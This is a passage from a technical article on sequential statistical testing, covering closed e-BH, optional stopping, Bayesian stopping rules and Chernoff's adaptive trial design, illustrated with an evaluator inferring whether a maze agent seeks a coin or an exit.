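The e-BH procedure is wasteful, because its proof counts the e-values of true hypotheses that it didn't reject and rounds down those that it did. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, recover much of this loss by applying the idea of closed testing to the false discovery rate. Their *closed e-BH* procedure can reject a set of hypotheses R if every combination S satisfies

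share of R that belongs to S ≤ alpha × average e-value in S

One of these combinations consists of exactly the true hypotheses. For that combination, the left side is the share of rejections that are false, and the average on the right has an expected value of at most 1. The false discovery rate is therefore at most alpha.

Closed e-BH rejects everything that e-BH does, and often more. In the example, it rejects six hypotheses instead of four. Xu, Solari and colleagues applied both procedures to monthly returns for 426 cryptocurrencies, where each null hypothesis stated that a currency had no positive return. With one investment strategy and an alpha of 0.05, they report nine rejections for closed e-BH and three for e-BH. They also cite a 2026 proof by Sun and Wang that closed e-BH is *admissible*, which means that no other valid procedure using the same e-values always rejects at least as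 much and sometimes more.

The sixth rejected hypothesis in the example has an e-value of only 4, which would be weak evidence in a test of that hypothesis alone. Closed e-BH can include it because the evidence against the other five is so strong that one probable mistake among six is acceptable. An evaluator would misuse the result by claiming that the agent doesn't fit that particular description.

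For the same reason, the evaluator can't freely pick a few rejections to report. But closed e-BH provides a collection of sets that satisfy the condition, and the evaluator can choose any of them after seeing the data. In the example, the evaluator can report the pair of hypotheses with e-values of 40 and 26, but not the pair with 26 and 18. The evaluator can also switch to the family-wise error rate and report only the two hypotheses that closed testing rejects.

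The evaluator can even choose alpha after seeing the data. Vovk (2026), in *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure*, gives a fast algorithm for finding the smallest alpha at which each number of rejections is possible. In the example, five rejections require an alpha of 0.051 and six require 0.091, and many evaluators would prefer the five. The procedure then guarantees that the false share divided by the reported alpha has an expected value of at most 1. Vovk shows that this is not quite the usual guarantee, since the false share can still exceed the reported alpha on average.

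### Testing many checkpoints or contexts

Sometimes the evaluator only wants to know whether the coin goal fails anywhere. Suppose each round has one independent trial in each of ten kinds of maze, and a separate bettor makes the exit bet in each kind. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares three ways of combining the bettors' wealth at an error limit alpha. With an alpha of 0.05, Bonferroni rejects the coin goal once any one bettor has 200, while the other two methods reject it once the average or the product of all ten bettors' wealth reaches 20. Averaging is never slower than Bonferroni, because one bettor with 200 is enough to bring the average to 20.

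The product is the fastest if the agent seeks the exit everywhere. It reaches 20 in the first round 88% of the time, while averaging needs at least three rounds and Bonferroni at least four. But if the agent seeks the exit in only one kind of maze, the nine losing bettors push the product toward zero, and it will probably never reach 20. Bonferroni takes 6.7 rounds on average in that case. Bharti and colleagues construct a test that balances averaging and multiplying. If the goal fails in only a few streams, the test's expected length grows with the logarithm of the number of streams, as Bonferroni's does. If the goal fails in many, adding streams reduces the expected length.

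An evaluator that has to label each checkpoint as seeking the coin or the exit benefits from knowing how many there are of each. Suppose it knows that exactly one of ten checkpoints seeks the exit. Any wrong answer then mislabels two checkpoints, so evidence against it accumulates at 2 × 0.832 = 1.664 per round. Without that knowledge, an answer could be wrong about a single checkpoint, and the rate would be only 0.832. In *Sequential multiple testing with multiple hypotheses and prior information*, Xing (2026) proves a lower bound on the expected length of any such test. The bound is inversely proportional to this rate, so knowing the count halves the bound. With three candidate goals and one checkpoint pursuing each, the evaluator has to rule out every swap of two labels and both ways of rotating all three.

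Such a test has to continue until the evidence about the slowest checkpoint is strong enough. Liu and Song (2026), in *Sequential Multiple Testing*, show that this waiting can lengthen even the best possible test by an amount proportional to the square root of ln(1/alpha). They also prove that several existing procedures stay within a fixed number of rounds of the best possible length as the error limits shrink.

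### Stopping many e-processes together

The e-BH procedure keeps its guarantee when the evaluator applies it after every trial and stops at any point, even when the list of rejections looks most useful. The evaluator must use the e-values as they stand when the test stops. The evaluator may end the trials for one checkpoint early and freeze its e-value, but can't go back and use the highest value each e-process reached.

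Using the highest e-value reached so far is safe in a test of a single goal and with Bonferroni, since both rely on Ville's inequality, but the proof for e-BH relies on expected values. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives an example of two dependent e-processes for which using the highest values raises the false discovery rate to about 1.08 × alpha. The rate stayed below alpha in the paper's simulation of 200 correlated hypotheses, but this is no longer guaranteed. If an evaluator uses the current values instead, further trials can undo a rejection. For instance, if the e-value of 26 in the example fell to 24 while the others stayed the same, e-BH would reject three hypotheses instead of four.

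A less obvious problem arises when the decision to stop uses information from outside an e-process. Suppose an evaluator runs two copies of a coin-seeking agent with the same random seed, so they make identical moves, and one copy is a trial ahead of the other. The evaluator always runs the trailing copy's first trial, but runs its second only if the leading copy went to the exit on that trial. The first trial multiplies the wealth by 1 on average. The second happens with probability 0.2 and, when it does, always multiplies the wealth by 4, so the expected final wealth is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. Wang and colleagues give a similar example with coin tosses, where the expected value is 1.25.

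The chance that the first copy's wealth ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%, so a separate test of that copy remains valid. But its wealth is no longer an e-value, so the evaluator can't safely average it with others or use it in e-BH. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the outcomes in each round depend on earlier rounds only through the conditions of the trial, such as the layout of the maze. Outcomes within a round may depend on one another in any way. Independent random seeds for each round would therefore fix the problem in this example.

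The same difficulty can arise with a single agent if two e-processes record its moves in different detail. The earlier test on pairs of moves, for example, failed when the evaluator could stop in the middle of a pair. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) shows that averaging such an e-process with a more detailed one can fail too. It fixes this with an *adjuster*, a function that shrinks the e-process so that it is valid for every stopping decision. One adjuster takes the square root of the highest value so far and subtracts 1. The original e-process must then reach 441 for the adjusted one to reach 20, which in the corridor means a lead of five exits instead of three. Adjusters also make it safe to use the highest values in e-BH, but Tavyrikov and colleagues found an appreciable loss of power.

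### Goals added after seeing the data

Observers often think of new hypotheses while watching an agent, but they can't test a hypothesis on the trials that suggested it. For example, if a coin-seeking agent completes three trials in each of 100 kinds of maze, there is a 55% chance that it goes to the exit all three times in at least one kind, which would give an e-value of 64 against the coin goal in that kind of maze.

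The e-process against a new hypothesis therefore has to start at 1 and use only trials run after the evaluator adds that hypothesis. If only one goal can be true, no other correction is necessary, because the true goal's e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whatever led the evaluator to add that goal. To limit the family-wise error rate when several hypotheses can be true, the evaluator must set aside part of alpha for late additions. For example, the original list could get half of alpha, the first new hypothesis a quarter and the next an eighth.

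When controlling the false discovery rate, the evaluator can treat each batch of new hypotheses as a separate study with its own trials. Vovk analyzes a series of such studies in which each study's hypotheses may depend on earlier results. If the evaluator runs closed e-BH at an alpha of 0.1 in a hundred studies, there is at most a 2.4% chance that the share of rejections that are false averages 0.2 or more.

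A new goal can also serve as a rival to the old ones without restarting their e-processes. If the agent's moves suggest that it is heading for the left-hand wall, the bettor against the coin goal can move some of the current wealth onto the wall goal before the next trial. Earlier trials are still scored by the bets in place at the time, and the bet on the wall goal gains only from later moves that this goal predicts.

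## Stopping when a Bayesian posterior is high enough

The error rates of a test describe how often it goes wrong over many agents. An evaluator with a single agent may want to know how probable it is, given these moves, that this agent seeks the coin. Bayes' rule gives that *posterior probability*, but it needs a *prior probability* for each goal before the first trial. In the form of odds on coin against exit:

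posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The evaluator can then run trials until one goal's posterior probability reaches 0.95, and accept that goal.

### A posterior of 0.95 as an SPRT

Suppose the agent seeks either the coin or the exit, and the evaluator gives each goal a prior probability of 0.5. The prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. A posterior of 0.95 means odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the evaluator accepts a goal once the agent's moves are at least 19 times as probable under it as under the other goal. Those are Wald's thresholds for an alpha and beta of 0.05, so the Bayesian rule and the SPRT stop at the same trial and accept the same goal. In the corridor, they stop when the agent has made three more moves toward one object than toward the other, which gives a posterior of 64/65, or 98.5%. The remaining 1/65 is also the SPRT's exact error rate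 for each goal.

An unequal prior moves the thresholds. The rule accepts the coin goal when the likelihood ratio of coin to exit reaches 19 divided by the prior odds on the coin, and it accepts the exit goal when the likelihood ratio of exit to coin reaches 19 times those odds. The test is still an SPRT as long as it starts between the two thresholds.

### Weighing errors against the price of a trial

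Nothing in Bayes' rule singles out 0.95. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, derived stopping rules from costs instead, with one cost for taking the wrong action and another for further sampling. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* works through the case of two hypotheses. After every trial, the evaluator compares two quantities:

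- The expected loss from stopping is the probability that the better verdict is wrong, times the loss if it is.
- The expected loss from continuing is the price of one trial plus the expected loss after it, assuming the best decisions from then on.

The evaluator continues while the expected reduction in loss from further trials exceeds their expected cost. The best rule has two fixed cutoffs on the posterior, so it is an SPRT, a fact Wald and Wolfowitz used in their proof that the SPRT is optimal.

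Suppose either kind of wrong verdict is as bad as running 100 extra trials, and the prior is even. If the evaluator stops when one object is two moves ahead, the expected loss from errors is equivalent to 5.9 trials and the test takes 2.9 trials on average, for a total of 8.8. The total is 6.4 with a lead of three and 7.0 with a lead of four. A lead of three gives the lowest total whenever a wrong verdict is as bad as about 44 to 154 extra trials.

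The evaluator has to look more than one trial ahead. When the coin leads by one, the next move can at most bring the two objects level, so it can't make the exit the better verdict. A single extra trial therefore doesn't reduce the expected loss, and an evaluator who considered only that trial would stop after the first move, with an error rate of 20%. The benefit comes from later trials, so the calculation has to assume the best decisions "from then on", which the evaluator finds by working backward or by repeated approximation.

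The two cutoffs also depend on each other. In one of QuantEcon's examples, doubling the loss from a false rejection lowers the rate of false rejections from 17.6% to 7.0% but raises the rate of missed rejections from 9.5% to 13.6%. Because rejecting the null now takes more evidence, the decision-maker accepts the null on weaker evidence than before.

### Why many Bayesians ignore the stopping rule

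The *likelihood principle* holds that two sets of data carry the same evidence about a hypothesis if their likelihoods are proportional. Suppose a record contains six coin moves and two exit moves. The posterior for the coin goal is 256/257 whether the evaluator planned eight trials or stopped because the coin was four moves ahead. A p-value would differ between these two stopping rules.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald give a short proof in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2020) that the stopping rule does not change the ratio. The moves and the rule together determine whether the test stops, so when it does stop, the probability of stopping given the moves is 1 under either goal and cancels from the ratio. Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded in 1963 that researchers may collect data until they have proven their point or run out of money or patience.

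The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended this view in 2014 with simulations that tested whether the reported odds were *calibrated*. Odds of 10 to 1 are calibrated if, among all experiments with those odds, the favored hypothesis is true ten times as often as the other. Rouder simulated experiments that continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or the sample size reached 25, and the reported odds matched the actual odds.

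The corridor example shows why. Suppose an evaluator hopes to reject the coin goal, stops as soon as moves toward the exit outnumber moves toward the coin by two, and gives up if this hasn't happened after ten trials. The evaluator will reject the coin goal for 98.1% of exit-seekers and 6.1% of coin-seekers. Every sequence that ends with this lead is 16 times as probable under the exit goal, so the two percentages have the same ratio. If half of all agents seek the exit, then 16 in 17 of the agents for which this biased test rejects the coin goal are exit-seekers, exactly as the posterior implies.

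A critic can reply that checking only once, after two trials, would have rejected the coin goal for 4% of coin-seekers rather than 6.1%. Both calculations are correct. They answer different questions, and Hendriksen and colleagues separate three things that people mean when they say that a method "handles" optional stopping:

- *Independence from the stopping rule*: the same data give the same posterior, whatever made the evaluator stop.
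- *Calibration*: reported odds match actual odds, on average over the prior.
- *Control of false rejections*: the probability of ever rejecting a true null stays below a stated limit.

For two simple goals and a prior fixed in advance, all three hold. An agent seeking the coin has at most a 1/16 chance of ever producing a likelihood ratio of 16 against the coin goal, however long the evaluator waits.

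### A strong prior can end the test before it starts

The two sides part company over what happens to each kind of agent. The table applies the 0.95 rule with different priors:

| Prior for the coin goal | Lead needed to accept coin | Lead needed to accept exit | Coin-seekers misjudged | Exit-seekers misjudged | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 4 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
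| 0.90 | 1 | 4 | 0.3% | 25% | 2.8% |
| 0.99 | none | – | 0% | 100% | 1% |

If the prior on the coin goal is 0.99, close to the 98% in the earlier example, the rule accepts that goal before any trial and misjudges every agent that seeks the exit. This makes the test useless for catching the rare agent with the wrong goal.

A Bayesian can defend the verdict because, if 99 in 100 agents trained this way seek the coin, accepting that goal is right 99% of the time, and trials cost money. If the verdict still seems reckless, the problem is that the 0.95 cutoff ignores how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose that deploying an exit-seeker by mistake does damage worth 10,000 trials, while wrongly rejecting a coin-seeker loses the equivalent of 100. Accepting the coin goal at once then has an expected loss of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 trials. The best rule waits until the coin is three moves ahead, which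 reduces the expected total loss, including the trials run, to about 7 trials and misjudges only 1.6% of exit-seekers.

This answers the objection only if the prior is sound. For an evaluator whose prior on the coin goal is 0.9999, the expected loss from accepting that goal without testing equals the loss from running one trial, so the evaluator again runs no test. Few evaluators could justify choosing between priors of 0.99 and 0.9999 for a new agent. The SPRT limits the probability of accepting the coin goal when the agent is an exit-seeker, and this limit holds however rare exit-seekers are. When a test is meant to check a confident belief about the agent, that limit is more useful than a low average error.

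### Priors that nobody believes

Calibration also averages over the prior for anything else a hypothesis leaves open, such as how strongly the agent prefers the exit. Most researchers use a default prior for these unknowns, chosen for convenience or for its mathematical properties. De Heide and Grünwald (2018) repeated Rouder's simulations with such priors in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*.

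In one example, de Heide and Grünwald tested whether a new fertilizer changes the average height of wheat from a known 1 meter. The default prior for the effect size is a Cauchy distribution, which gives very large effects a substantial probability. When they drew the true effects from this prior, the reported odds were calibrated, with or without optional stopping. They then fixed the new average at 1.3 meters. With ten observations per experiment, calibration was slightly off. When they stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, the reported odds were on average well above the actual ones. This is probably because experiments stop early when the effect happens to look large, and large effects are plausible under the prior.

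A similar error can occur in the corridor. Suppose the alternative to the coin goal is a half-and-half mixture of the exit and nearest-object goals. After three exit moves in a row, the calculated odds against the coin goal are 40 to 1. But if every agent that doesn't seek the coin heads for the nearest object, the actual odds are 16 to 1.

De Heide and Grünwald accept that this is not a problem for someone who truly believes the prior, but they doubt that many users do. Jeffreys' prior, a common default for two-outcome trials, makes a probability within 0.01 of either 0 or 1 ten times as likely as one between 0.49 and 0.51. Anyone who believed it should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the probability is in the first range and loses 100 cents if it is in the second. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several Bayesians who use the prior, and most declined.

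Some default priors fail even the simplest requirement, that the prior not depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior changes with the sampling plan, and a popular prior for regression changes with the experimental conditions tested so far. An evaluator who stops unexpectedly then doesn't know which prior to use, and calibration may be undefined.

De Heide and Grünwald cite simulations by Schönbrodt and colleagues (2017) of a Bayesian version of the t-test, a standard test of an average. With thresholds chosen to limit missed rejections, the Bayesian version needed considerably fewer observations than the ordinary t-test. But those thresholds came from a table of simulated error rates, so the guarantee for this Bayesian procedure is a frequentist one.

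### When a Bayes factor is an e-value

If the null is simple, a Bayes factor is an e-value for any prior on the alternative, because averaging over that prior amounts to splitting the money among several bets. With the half-and-half mixture above, the evaluator can therefore reject the coin goal once the Bayes factor reaches 20 and keep the false rejection rate below 5%, although the test will take longer if the prior on the alternative is bad.

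This no longer holds when the null includes a prior over b, because the Bayes factor is then fair only on average over the levels of competence, as the earlier example with coin probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 showed. If the evaluator gives each of those levels a weight of one half and suspects a competent exit-seeker, a threshold of 20 leads to false rejection for about 7% of clumsy coin-seekers. If the evaluator gives clumsiness a weight of only 0.1, that rises to about 18%, although the average over all coin-seekers is only 3%. In general, a threshold of 1/alpha guarantees only that the false rejection rate at a given level is at most alpha divided by that level's weight.

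Hendriksen and colleagues call this averaged guarantee "semi-frequentist" and consider it too weak for high-stakes final decisions, though often sufficient for exploration. The reverse information projection chooses the weights in the null so that the guarantee holds for every coin-seeker. For some nuisance parameters, a standard prior already achieves this. The best-known example is the unknown spread of the data in a t-test, where changing the unit of measurement turns one value of the parameter into another. The guarantee still requires a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the unit. Two-outcome trials lack this symmetry, so the evaluator can't count on a similar prior for b.

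In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) compare the two measures against 21 criteria from rival schools of statistics. They find that a Bayes factor with a fully subjective prior keeps a clear meaning under optional stopping but doesn't generally provide valid error rates, whereas an e-process can provide both. Two of the three helped develop e-values, but the paper also lists drawbacks: e-values don't generally satisfy the strict likelihood principle, and two analysts with the same data can reach different e-values by betting differently.

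An e-process is valid at every stopping time, including when the evaluator's posterior reaches 0.95 or when another trial isn't worth running. The evaluator can therefore use a prior and a list of losses to decide when to stop, and then report the e-value against each goal to readers who don't share the prior. Polson and colleagues similarly distinguish the inequality that guarantees an error rate from the losses that determine the best threshold.

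### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

An evaluator who keeps checking p-values will eventually reject a hypothesis about the agent's goal even if it is true. In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) asked when a Bayesian could similarly design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. This is usually impossible because the posterior, averaged over all possible results, equals the prior, so if some results raise the probability, others must lower it.

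Suppose an evaluator in the corridor example starts with an even prior and keeps testing, forever if necessary, until the coin goal's posterior falls below 0.05. The evaluator will reach that threshold with every exit-seeker but only 1 in 64 coin-seekers, and so should expect to reach it 51% of the time. The averaging argument requires a *proper* prior, one whose total probability is 1, and can fail for the improper priors that some default methods use.

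A proper prior still doesn't protect against possibilities to which it gives zero probability. Suppose an evaluator considers every exit probability between 0 and 1 equally likely and wants to know whether the agent prefers the exit, meaning that it goes there more than half the time. After four exit moves in a row, the posterior probability that it does is 97%. An agent that heads for the nearest object, and so goes to the exit with probability 0.5, has no preference. Yet the posterior passes 95% within ten trials for 11% of such agents, and by the law of the iterated logarithm it eventually passes 95% for all of them. The evaluator doesn't expect these errors because the prior gives zero probability to an exit probability of exactly 0.5.

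*When Several Bayesians Agree* (2022) extends the analysis to an onlooker who accepts the investigator's statistical model but has a different prior. If the onlooker gives the nearest-object goal a prior of one half and spreads the rest evenly over all exit probabilities, four exit moves in a row make a preference for the exit only 74% probable. If the investigator reports the likelihoods of the candidate goals alongside the posterior, the onlooker can redo the calculation with their own prior.

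### Stopping when an estimate is precise

Bayesian stopping is already in use for testing AI models, though for a different purpose. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, released a free tool called *optstop*. As AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains, a typical evaluation runs every task the same number of times, even after some results have become precise. The tool tracks a *credible interval*, a range that contains the model's success rate with a stated posterior probability, and stops under either of two rules:

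- *Precision*: the interval is narrow enough.
- *Stabilization*: the interval has stopped changing.

It applies these rules both to repeated runs of one task and to groups of tasks, using a model that pools information across tasks while letting their success rates differ. If neither rule is met, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of failing 50 times in a row. With a uniform prior over success rates, those 50 failures leave an interval only about seven percentage points wide, so a precision rule might stop the test before the first success. For a dangerous ability, that success may be what the test is meant to find. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

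Pilditch reports in *Knowing When to Stop* that optstop removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine settings, with overall conclusions equivalent to those of the full runs. The design had 200 tasks with ten runs each, and AISI notes that leaner designs would save less. It also notes that tasks must come in random order so that early estimates aren't biased.

The tool estimates how often something happens rather than testing hypotheses, so it has no null hypothesis and no limit on false rejections. An evaluator could use the same approach to estimate how often the corridor agent goes to the exit, but the number of trials would depend on how narrow the interval must be, not on which goals the evaluator is comparing. Narrowing a 95% interval to a width of 0.3 takes roughly 25 trials for a coin-seeker, whereas the SPRT separates the coin goal from the exit goal in about 5. If two goals predicted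 exit rates of 20% and 30%, an interval that wide would often contain both rates.

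## Choosing each trial from earlier results

Corridor trials separate the coin goal from the exit goal quickly but from the nearest-object goal slowly. Once a few trials have nearly ruled out the exit goal, it is better for the evaluator to switch to a maze that distinguishes the two remaining goals. The choice of maze then depends on what the agent has already done, but many statistical methods assume a design fixed in advance. Likelihood ratios and e-values remain valid without that assumption, as long as the evaluator chooses both the trial and the bet before seeing that trial's outcome.

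### Why the guarantee survives

Suppose the evaluator builds a second layout with a fork. One branch leads to the coin and the other to a worthless key, which is closer. The exit is equally far by either branch. An agent takes the coin's branch with probability 0.8 if it seeks the coin, 0.5 if it seeks the exit, and 0.2 if it heads for the nearest object.

In the corridor and at the fork alike, a coin-seeker turns away from the coin with probability 0.2. Every way of dividing the money between the two moves therefore has an average multiplier of 1 in both layouts, if the coin goal is true. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, give a short proof that this is enough:

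- Take everything that has happened so far, together with the trial the evaluator has just picked. Given both, the next multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 under the null.
- Average over all the trials the evaluator might have picked, including random picks. The result is still at most 1.
- The expected wealth after the next trial is therefore no higher than the present wealth, and Ville's inequality follows as before.

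The proof holds even if the evaluator wants to reject the coin goal and keeps returning to whichever layout has produced the strongest evidence against it. The chance of a false rejection still stays below 5%. However, the odds must match the layout. If a layout makes the coin so attractive that a coin-seeker goes to the exit in only one of 17 trials, a unit staked on the exit must return 17 units instead of 5.

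Each factor must be a valid e-value given the earlier results, as when a second team takes over a test. Ramdas and Wang call such factors *sequential e-values*. It isn't enough for each e-value to be valid by itself because, as Chugg and colleagues point out, someone could stop at whichever one happens to be largest. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the methods clinical trial designers use to change a trial midway are formally equivalent to tests built from sequential e-values.

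The matrix SPRT also keeps its error limit because the evaluator's rule for picking layouts does not depend on the agent's goal. The probability of each pick is therefore the same in the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio, and cancels.

When an evaluator tests many checkpoints with e-BH, later trials can undo an earlier rejection. Choosing trials adaptively can prevent this. Lin and colleagues prove that e-BH never withdraws a rejection if the evaluator stops running trials on a checkpoint after rejecting its hypothesis.

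### What breaks it

Statisticians call a bet *predictable* if it uses only what the bettor knew before the outcome. *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025) applies such bets to clinical trials. There, a bet may depend on earlier data and on anything visible beforehand that doesn't reveal the result being bet on. In the maze, the evaluator may look at the layout and every earlier trial, but must place the bet before the agent starts to turn.

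*Discarding runs after viewing them* breaks the guarantee. Suppose the evaluator reruns every trial in which the agent goes to the coin, in case it was stuck, and records only the second run. A coin-seeker's recorded exit rate rises from 20% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. The exit bet now multiplies the wealth by 1.6 on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 rises from 1.6% to 18%. *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization* (2026) describes the same problem in a simpler setting. A test stays valid if someone multiplies its e-process by a random number, drawn independently of the data, whose expected value is at most 1. If they redraw until the number exceeds 1, they change the experiment and lose the guarantee.

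*Rewriting predictions after seeing the result* does similar damage. An evaluator might decide, whenever the agent goes to the exit, that the coin was in plain view and a coin-seeker would have missed it only 10% of the time. An exit move then multiplies the money by 8 instead of 4, while a coin move still multiplies it by 1/4, so the average multiplier is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1.8. The revised prediction may be sensible, but the evaluator can apply it only to later trials. *Evidence-Gated Research* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when an automated search should replace its current model. It fixes the new candidate, the model it has to beat and the required margin before the data for that comparison arrive.

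*Memory between trials* is the hardest of the three to notice, because the evaluator does nothing wrong. The agent described earlier repeats its previous move on half of all trials and chooses afresh on the rest. The SPRT, which counts every trial, wrongly rejected the coin goal for 11.9% of coin-seekers with this habit. Suppose the evaluator instead bets only on trials that follow an exit move, regarding each exit move as a surprise worth checking. After an exit move, such a coin-seeker goes to the exit again with probability 0.6. The evaluator therefore wins 60% of these bets at odds meant for 20%, and will eventually reject the true goal with certainty. Adaptive choice can thus turn a moderate error in the model into a test that always fails, given enough trials.

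As with the SPRT, the evaluator can fix this by resetting the agent before every trial or by using probabilities conditional on the past, as Ramdas and colleagues do in defining their bets. With conditional probabilities, a one-unit bet on a repeated exit should return 1.67 units for this agent, not 5. This method requires the evaluator to know what the agent remembers.

### Chernoff's procedure

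Validity leaves open which trial to run. The statistician Herman Chernoff published an answer in 1959, and Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, set it out for any finite list of hypotheses. After each trial, the evaluator does the following:

1. Find the leading goal, the one under which the behavior so far is most probable.
2. If it beats every rival by the threshold, stop and accept it.
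3. Otherwise, suppose that the leading goal is true. For each layout, compute the KL from that goal to each rival.
4. Choose the mix of layouts that makes the smallest average KL to any rival as large as possible, and draw the next layout at random from that mix.

Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, describe the fourth step as a game in which the experimenter picks the trial and Nature picks the rival. Taking the trial with the largest KL divergence would be unwise, because the test has to reject every rival and a trial that is good for rejecting one may be poor for rejecting another.

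When the coin goal leads, the corridor has a KL of 0.832 to the exit goal and 0.193 to the nearest-object goal. At the fork these values are swapped. Either layout alone has a smallest KL of 0.193, but an even mix gives (0.832 + 0.193)/2 = 0.512 against both rivals. By the closest-rival rule, a test with a threshold of 40 then takes ln 40 / 0.512, or about 7 trials, instead of about 19. Strictly alternating the layouts gives the same mix without random draws. Four coin moves in a row are then enough to reach the threshold, compared with eight in the corridor alone, because each pair multiplies both ratios by 4 × 1.6 = 6.4, and 6.4² is just over 40.

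The true average is about 8.5 trials, still less than half of the corridor's 19.5, because the two rivals are now tied and the test has to continue until it rules out the slower one. Deshmukh, Bhashyam and Veeravalli (2019), in *Sequential Controlled Sensing for Composite Multihypothesis Testing*, give a lower bound on the average number of trials that holds at any error rate, not only as the error rate approaches zero. For errors of 5%, the bound is 2.65 divided by the best achievable smallest KL. For a coin-seeker, this gives a minimum average of 13.7 trials for tests that use only the corridor and 5.2 for tests that use both layouts.

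The best mix depends on which goal leads:

| Leading goal | Smallest KL, corridor only | Smallest KL, fork only | Best mix | Smallest KL, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.193 | 0.193 | half and half | 0.512 |
| Exit | 0.193 | 0.223 | fork only | 0.223 |
| Nearest object | 0.223 | 0.193 | corridor only | 0.223 |

Like the matrix SPRT, Chernoff's procedure is asymptotically optimal as the permitted errors shrink, whichever goal is true. But the second row of the table shows that an asymptotically optimal choice can be slower in a short test. At the fork, two rival goals are tied for closest to an exit-seeker's, and a test that stays there takes 27.2 trials on average, like the test of a nearest-object agent in the corridor. Alternating the layouts lowers the smallest KL slightly, to 0.208, but leaves only one close rival, and the test takes about 20 trials. Staying at the fork, the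 asymptotically optimal choice, is better only at much stricter thresholds.

Nearly all of the saving in this example comes from having the fork at all, and a fixed alternation is enough to achieve it. Adaptive choice matters more when there are many possible trials and most are uninformative. Meeter and colleagues simulated a search for the one coin in a set that lands heads 45% of the time instead of 50%. With three coins, Chernoff's procedure took 1,518 tosses on average and tossing coins at random took 2,695. With twelve coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206.

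### When the leading goal is wrong

The closest-rival rule predicts about 917 tosses in that search, regardless of the number of coins. Most of the 6,060 tosses went toward finding out which coin should lead. Chernoff's procedure plans every trial as if the current leader were correct, and early on the leader is often wrong. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, concedes that the procedure treats an estimate from a few observations "with as much respect" as one from many.

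The procedure can fail to separate two goals while a third wrongly leads. In a third layout, the coin and the exit are together at one end of a corridor, and a key is nearer to the agent at the other end. Coin-seekers and exit-seekers both go to the shared end with probability 0.8, and a nearest-object agent does so with probability 0.2. While the nearest-object goal leads, the procedure uses only this layout, because it gives a KL of 0.832 to both rivals. If the agent actually seeks the coin, the trials will soon end that lead, but until then the evaluator learns nothing about whether the agent wants the coin or the exit.

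Chernoff's proof avoided such cases by requiring every trial to distinguish between every pair of hypotheses. Even a trial chosen while the wrong goal leads then gives some evidence for the true goal over each rival. The corridor and the fork meet this condition, but the third layout doesn't. Without it, according to Nitinawarat and colleagues, the true goal may take the lead too slowly or not at all, because the choice of trial depends only on which goal leads, not by how much.

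The remedy is forced exploration. The evaluator picks a number a greater than 1 and, just after trials 1, a, a², a³ and so on (rounded up), chooses the next layout uniformly at random, whichever goal is leading. With a = 1.5, this happens in 12 of the first hundred trials and 18 of the first thousand. The forced trials become so rare that they don't affect the long-run speed. But they must not become rare too quickly, because the chance that a wrong goal still leads after k trials falls as a power of k, and a has to be close enough to 1 to make that power large. With this change, the procedure is asymptotically optimal as long as each pair of goals differs in at least one layout.

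Not every problem requires the forced trials. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (Cohen and Zhao, 2014) studies the search for one abnormal process among many, where checking one process can't distinguish between the others. Chernoff's original procedure is asymptotically optimal there even without forced trials. So is a simpler rule with no random draws, which always checks either the leading suspect or the runner-up, depending on which kind of check is more informative. The simpler rule was faster than Chernoff's in tests of realistic length. In an earlier simulation with three coins, Meeter and colleagues cut the average from 201 tosses to 115 by checking the runner-up instead of drawing at random among the coins that weren't leading.

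Switching back and forth between layouts may also be impractical. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli mention an older alternative by Kiefer and Sacks that switches only once, from an initial exploratory phase to the mix that suits whichever goal leads at that point. When layouts differ in cost, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli choose the mix that maximizes the smallest KL per unit of cost and keep the same stopping rule. For a coin-seeker in the example, the fork remains the better choice unless a fork trial costs more than about 4.3 times as much as a corridor trial.

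This assumes that each goal fixes the probabilities in each layout. If the agent's competence is unknown, each goal covers a range of probabilities. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extends Chernoff's result to infinitely many possibilities. Deshmukh and colleagues plan each trial from the best-fitting probabilities and compare the best fit under one hypothesis with the best fit under another. Their threshold has to rise slowly as trials accumulate to keep the error rate within its limit. Chernoff notes that the theory fails when two hypotheses share a border, such as "goes to the coin at least 60% of the time" and "less than 60%". For an agent at the border, the smallest KL is zero in every layout, so no choice of trials can help distinguish the hypotheses.

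## What the guarantees are worth when the behavioral model is wrong

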